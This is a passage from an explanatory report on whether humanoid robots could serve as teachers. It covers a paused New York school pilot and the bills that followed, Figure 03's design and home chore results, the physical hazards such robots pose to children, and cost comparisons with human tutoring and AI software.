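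On 24 July, State Education Commissioner Betty Rosa wrote to the district that she remained concerned. One reason, according to Marcelo (2026) in *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher*, was that the district had assured her staff that the robot wouldn't deliver instruction, but it was called a "tutoring platform" in a presentation to the district's own board. Hours later, the district paused the pilot to work on privacy agreements and talk to residents, according to Manno (2026) in *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*. There is no later report that it has resumed.

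Three days after the pause, the union asked for statewide limits on AI in schools and "heightened protections" against humanoids, as Gould (2026) reported in *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union*. Legislators then introduced two proposals:

- The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law* (2026), from Yudelka Tapia, would keep humanoids out of lessons in public and private schools, except as objects of study in courses such as robotics or for demonstrations and research. Sally could stay in a robotics class for students to examine, but it couldn't answer their questions about the lesson. The bill would also stop schools' AI systems from collecting data about students' emotions.
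- The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A11693* (2026), a companion to Shelley Mayer's bill in the Senate, would make public school districts and charter schools ban AI humanoids from teaching, tutoring and grading, but would let them decide on other uses.

Mayer's reason concerns the robot's human shape. She argues that young children may mistake a robot's imitation of empathy for a real relationship (Whittaker, 2026, *Bans on robot teachers introduced*). Her argument applies more strongly to kindergarten than to a high school robotics course. Neither bill would cover a robot that a family bought for its home.

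Salamanca has no results from the robot. Beehler had planned to judge the program mainly by what students and teachers said about it, which may be a weak test given how generous Sievers' students were. Realbotix also planned to measure how well students mastered the material. Neither described a comparison group, although one would have been easy to set up. Some classes could have used Optio on laptops while others used both Optio and Sally, and the difference in their results would have shown what the robot added.

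### An adult-sized robot in San Diego

Altus Schools, a group of charter schools in San Diego, has been using two Ameca robots since January 2026. Together they cost $500,000. The robots are 6 feet 2 inches tall, have gray silicone faces and use ChatGPT to talk. Students, many of whom have fallen behind at other schools, meet them at Altus's learning centers with an adult present.

A reporter for Voice of San Diego watched two middle school students interview an Ameca robot that was playing the inventor Nikola Tesla. The robot and the students interrupted each other, and it spoke so fast that they had to ask for its introduction three more times as they took notes. Cathryn Rambo, the dean of academic studies, called the lesson "clunky" and said it was the first time she had tried it. One lesson is weak evidence, but Sievers had the same trouble taking turns with Pepper.

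Altus asks students to describe the robot in three words before and after they work with it. The most common word is "creepy", though some students drop it by the end. The school hopes for better test scores but has no performance data yet. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University, dismissed the physical robot as "a show, a charade, a spectacle". Rambo replied, in effect, that exposure is part of the point, because one student might decide to become a robotics engineer. That could happen even if the robot taught badly, but it could also happen with a much cheaper robot that students build themselves.

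South Korea tried robots in schools much earlier. In 2010 the city of Daegu put 29 English-teaching robots called Engkey, each about a meter tall, into elementary schools. Teachers in the Philippines controlled many of them remotely and spoke through them, so those children were having a video lesson with a person. Robots have become more independent since then, but *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026), a study of music lessons in a kindergarten, still describes long-term interaction with little human help as difficult.

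### From a tabletop robot to a walking one

Most of the robots in this research are small and stay in one place. Minnie and Misty fit on a table, and the humanoid in the Dutch study, Nao, is 58 centimeters tall. Even the adult-sized robots in San Diego don't walk. Figure 03 can walk and is about as tall as an adult.

Children's comfort with a small robot may not extend to a tall one. One child in the reading study liked Misty because it was "really cute", but few people would say that of a robot taller than themselves. A tall robot might also seem more like an authority, and children could lose the feeling that nobody is judging them. But children may get used to a large robot that lives with them, as some students in San Diego seem to have done after a short time.

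A robot may not need to look or act human to help a child learn. The University of Chicago's *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend to be* describes robots that helped teach empathy and conflict resolution in a fourth-grade classroom. The researchers found that the robots, which spoke plainly and claimed no feelings or life story, could supplement the lessons effectively.

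A full-sized humanoid's hands might give it an advantage that studies of small robots couldn't test. It could set up a science experiment, build a model with a child or show a five-year-old how to hold a pencil. Walking would help only if the lesson moved around the house, such as from the kitchen scales to the garden. A trial could compare the same tutor on a tablet, in a small robot and in a humanoid to see whether any of this improves learning, and it should test the children again after the novelty has worn off.

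## How close is a household robot teacher, and what would it cost?

Companies could already build a humanoid that talks a child through a lesson, but none has shown that a child would be safe alone with one. Figure 03, the robot that walked in beside Melania Trump at the White House, failed almost half of its chores in the latest home test its maker has published. A $25,000 robot used for five years would cost $5,000 a year before repairs, while an AI tutor on a phone or laptop can cost less than $50.

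### How Figure 03 works

Figure 03 has cameras in its head and palms, touch sensors in its fingertips, a microphone, and sensors that track the position of its joints. The palm cameras let it see inside a cupboard when its arm blocks the view from its head. Figure AI says each fingertip can detect a force of three grams, roughly a paperclip's weight, which helps the robot sense when an object is about to slip.

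An AI model called Helix turns this information into movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers that run at different speeds:

- System 2 interprets the scene and instructions such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and works out the order of the actions.
- System 1 converts each action into target positions for all the joints, 200 times a second.
- System 0 moves the joints toward those targets and keeps the robot balanced, 1,000 times a second. It learned to do this in simulation by imitating more than 1,000 hours of human movement.

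If a child asked for a box of counters from a shelf, System 2 would identify the box and plan the walk, reach, grasp and return. System 1 would guide the hand, and System 0 would shift the robot's weight as the arm stretched. If the child then asked why 1/3 is bigger than 1/4, the robot would need a different system to answer.

That system would have to recognize speech, work out a reply with a language model and speak it aloud. Figure 03 has suitable hardware, including a speaker nearly four times as powerful as its predecessor's. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment of robots for the research organization Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that Figure AI has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them track their progress through a chore. The company could presumably use a similar connection for lessons. It would also need a curriculum and a record of what each child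 knows, as it would for a tablet tutor.

Figure AI's newest model, Helix 2.5, may be even further from teaching than its predecessor, Helix 02, which started from a model that had already learned from images and text. The company trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index, its collection of recordings of human activity, according to a detailed Korean account of the release, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026). Such recordings can help a robot learn tasks like folding towels, but they contain very little history or algebra.

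A robot teacher needs to talk well, judge when to help and be safe to have around. Language models can already do much of the talking and some of the judging. Figure AI is working mainly on chores. Those skills would help a robot teacher fetch materials or set up an experiment, but not judge when a child needs a hint. Safety around children is a separate problem, since the robot would have to notice a toddler crawling behind it while it explained fractions.

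### The test in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026 the company's founder, Brett Adcock, announced the results of its largest home test so far. Adcock (2026) wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the Bay Area to see whether the robot could work in places it had never been.

Figure AI collected no training data in those homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot too. But the robot had practiced the same three chores elsewhere, and the company used a separately trained version of Helix 2.5 for each. Park gives these results, alongside those of a model that had the same practice but no training on Index:

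| Chore | Completed with Helix 2.5 | Completed without Index training |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Picking up 13 to 15 toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All trials | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

This is real progress, because the comparison suggests that watching people helps a robot a great deal, and most earlier demonstrations took place in rooms the robot already knew. The scoring was also strict. A robot failed if it put away only 14 of 15 toys, ran out of time, or needed a person to step in for safety. A robot with an 89% chance of folding each towel correctly would fold all four correctly only about 63% of the time, assuming each attempt was independent.

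Families want chores finished, but at these rates the robot would make the bed, fold the towels and pick up the toys, all three, in only about one attempt out of six, assuming success at one chore didn't affect the others.

Some competitors were unimpressed. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes Sunday Robotics head Tony Zhao as saying that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. Sunday reported that its own robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The two companies' results aren't directly comparable, because Sunday's robot handled one garment per attempt and Figure AI's handled four towels. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, argued that the 44% failure rate shows Figure AI's robot can't generalize at all. That seems too harsh, since a robot that couldn't generalize probably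 wouldn't have made 94 beds in unfamiliar homes.

Figure AI itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). None of the three chores involved teaching, so the results provide little evidence of how the robot would handle a lesson.

### How soon could families have one?

In an interview published on 16 November 2026, Adcock said he hoped that a Figure robot would be able to do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", which means by about May 2027. He stressed that he couldn't promise it (Modern Robotics, *Leader spotlight*, 2026). Sales to consumers would come later, once the company had shown that the robot was safe and reliable.

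This target can be checked, unlike Melania Trump's "very soon", but it concerns chores, and meeting it would not make a robot a teacher.

Modern Robotics notes that no one has independently tested Figure AI's home demonstrations. In November Adcock posted a 41-second video in which Figure 03 found an apple again after a person moved the table. A short clip can show that a robot succeeded once, but not how often it fails. An outside group could learn much more by choosing the homes and chores itself, counting every attempt and recording each time a person helped.

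In Epoch AI's February 2026 assessment, Rivière and Denain considered tidying a bedroom and folding basic laundry "validated in lab", meaning that robots had shown most of the necessary skills under controlled conditions. Cleaning a whole kitchen still had "significant limits", and cooking simple meals was at an early research stage. Robots were two to ten times slower than people at household tasks. That matters little for laundry, which a robot can do while everyone is out, but it matters more in a lesson, where a child would be waiting for the next counter.

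At that time Figure AI hadn't shown that its robot could tidy an unfamiliar home, so the September test filled one of the gaps the report identified. The robot didn't reach the reliability that Rivière and Denain considered commercially important. They estimated that a robot that successfully handled laundry and cleaning more than 90% of the time could find a large market at around $20,000.

The closest competitor in the home is probably 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In October 2026, 1X was still taking pre-orders and said that American deliveries would start that year. Salvador reports that NEO will come with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it through harder tasks. Remote supervision is sensible for chores, but a family using NEO as a tutor would want to know whether a stranger could see and hear the lesson.

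### Physical safety around children

According to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), Figure 03 is 173 centimeters tall and weighs 61 kilograms, about three times as much as a typical six-year-old. It can carry 20 kilograms and walk at 1.2 meters a second, a relaxed human pace.

A fall is much more dangerous than a slow bump. At its top walking speed, Figure 03 has about 44 joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times its speed squared). If it fell and its center of mass dropped 0.8 meters, gravity would release about 480 joules, 11 times as much. A child underneath wouldn't absorb all that energy, but could still be badly hurt.

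Falls also complicate the usual emergency stop. Cutting the power can make many machines safer, but a two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright. It would have to sit, kneel or hold still first, which takes time and may be impossible after a fault. NEO reduces the problem by weighing about 30 kilograms, roughly half as much as Figure 03. A tutor on a heavy wheeled base, or one that sat on a table, would avoid most of the problem.

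The arms are another hazard because they can swing faster than the robot walks and can trap a small hand. Figure AI has put foam around places that could pinch and covered the robot in soft fabric. Its fingertip sensors can limit how hard it grips, but they can't detect a child touching its elbow or standing against its leg. The cameras might detect the child in time if nothing blocks their view.

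Figure AI's page about the robot names only one safety standard, UN38.3, a set of United Nations tests for lithium batteries in transport. The robot's battery has passed these tests, which cover hazards such as vibration, impact and short circuits. Passing is necessary because damaged lithium batteries can burn fiercely, but the tests don't show how a battery will behave after years of daily charging in a home.

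Other standards come closer to covering what a robot teacher would do. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people in daily life, and UL 3300 covers consumer robots, including those used for education and entertainment. An international committee has been developing rules for robots that must actively keep their balance, but these rules are for industrial use. Existing limits on how hard an industrial robot may press against a worker rely heavily on pain tests with 100 adult volunteers, so they can't simply be applied to children.

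American law generally doesn't require a company to get a household robot approved before selling it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a product is dangerous. Products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under need independent testing for hazards such as lead and small parts, though a lead test wouldn't show whether a robot might fall on someone. A robot sold for chores probably wouldn't count as a children's product, even if parents also used it as a tutor.

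### The former safety head's lawsuit

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleged that the company fired him after he warned Adcock and other executives that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to the complaint, a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

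Figure AI replied that it had fired him for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. Modern Robotics reports that none of his claims had been tested at trial as of early December 2026.

Gruendel was in a good position to know about the robots' dangers, but he and the company both have a stake in the case. He lost his job in September 2025, a month before Figure AI introduced Figure 03, so even a verdict in his favor wouldn't establish how safe the current robot is. The company could answer much of the technical question now by publishing how hard Figure 03 can hit, how often it falls and what happens when its software fails.

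### What would a robot cost each year?

Figure AI hasn't announced a consumer price. Rivière and Denain list Figure 03 at $130,000, while Kali Fontanilla assumed around $25,000 when she defended robot teachers. The lower figure is reasonable for a future household model, since it is close to NEO's price. Spread over five years, $25,000 comes to $5,000 a year.

A household robot may not last five years. Fox reports that Figure AI introduced Figure 02 in August 2024 and had retired most of those robots by October 2026 by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel. If a family's robot lasted only two years, the cost would rise to $12,500 a year. If it lasted five years but annual repairs and service cost a tenth of the purchase price, the cost would be $7,500 a year.

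Software is far cheaper than a robot. The nonprofit Khan Academy has charged families $44 a year for its AI tutor, Khanmigo, and a general chatbot subscription typically costs about $20 a month.

A Chicago program that Jonathan Guryan and colleagues evaluated in randomized trials is a good benchmark for human tutoring. Teenagers met a tutor in pairs every school day, and their math scores rose by 0.18 to 0.40 standard deviations. The program cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student in the mid-2010s, or very roughly $5,000 to $6,000 today. A later version in which students alternated between a tutor and a computer cost about 30% less and also raised scores.

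The table shows these costs in total for a district of 10,000 students, with one robot per student and no discounts. Public schools spent about $16,500 per student in 2023.

| Option | Per student per year | District per year |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 at $130,000, over five years | $26,000 | $260 million |
| Humanoid at $25,000, over five years | $5,000 | $50 million |
| NEO at $20,000, over five years | $4,000 | $40 million |
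| NEO by subscription | $5,988 | $60 million |
| Daily human tutoring in pairs | $5,000–6,000 | $50–60 million |
| General chatbot subscription | $240 | $2.4 million |
| Khanmigo at the family price | $44 | $440,000 |
| All current school spending | $16,500 | $165 million |

At $25,000 each, the robots would take up 30% of the district's current total spending. The district would also have to find or borrow $250 million at the start. Daily human tutoring costs about as much per student, but a district can limit it to the students who most need help. It could limit robots to those students too, but the robots have no test results to compare with tutoring's good ones.

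The same language model can run on a tablet, so the robot's body would have to justify nearly all of the extra cost. Even if the body added 0.20 standard deviations, which was robots' advantage over screens across earlier studies, the district would pay almost $5,000 a year per student for it. The Chicago program produced a similar or larger gain for about the same money.

### Sharing, leasing and cheaper robots

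Sharing robots among students would lower the cost most. Figure 03 can run for about five hours on a charge, enough for ten half-hour lessons a day. If each student had two lessons a week, one $25,000 robot could serve 25 students for $200 per student per year. The district would need 400 robots instead of 10,000, at a cost of $2 million a year.

But an adult would probably have to be in the room. If an aide who cost the school $40,000 a year supervised one robot full-time, that would add $1,600 per student, eight times the robot's cost per student. One aide could perhaps supervise several robots, or several dozen children using tablets instead. A robot shared at school also wouldn't be the "always available" home tutor that Melania Trump described. Two siblings could share one at home for $2,500 each, as long as they didn't need help at the same time.

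Adcock expects families would probably lease a home robot. Leasing spares them a large upfront payment, and a good contract would make the company responsible for breakdowns and outdated models. But leasing doesn't necessarily lower the total cost, since a NEO subscriber would have paid more than the purchase price after 41 months.

Prices could fall quickly. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that the company has built its 1,000th Figure 03 and that each one costs 90% less to make than its predecessor, though buyers benefit only if the company passes on the savings. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, reports that a San Francisco start-up already sells a much simpler household robot, the Nori A3, for $1,688. Over five years that is $338 a year, not much more than a chatbot subscription. The Nori A3 is meant for people who want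 to train and customize their own robot, not for parents who want a finished tutor. Still, its price shows that $25,000 may not remain realistic for long.

### Would it help families who can't afford a tutor?

At $5,000 a year, a robot costs as much as 100 hours with a human tutor who charges $50 an hour, or almost three hours a week during the school year. So a family that can afford the robot can usually afford a tutor. The robot would cost a family of four at the 2025 federal poverty line ($32,150) more than 15% of its income.

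The robot does have an advantage for families who would use it a lot. If two children each had an hour with it every day, it would cost about $7 an hour, much less than any private tutor charges. And if parents had already bought a humanoid to do the laundry, adding a tutor might cost them only a software subscription. But the first families to buy a laundry robot could probably already pay for tutoring.

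Public money could close that gap. The federal Title I program for schools with many poor students distributes about $18 billion a year. Spending all of it on $25,000 robots, at $5,000 a year each, would cover roughly 3.7 million children, or about one public school student in 13, and leave nothing for the teachers and aides the program now funds.

Public money would reach many more children if spent on software, even if each child also needed a laptop. A $300 laptop and five years of Khanmigo cost $520 in total, so a district could provide both to 48 children for the price of one $25,000 robot.
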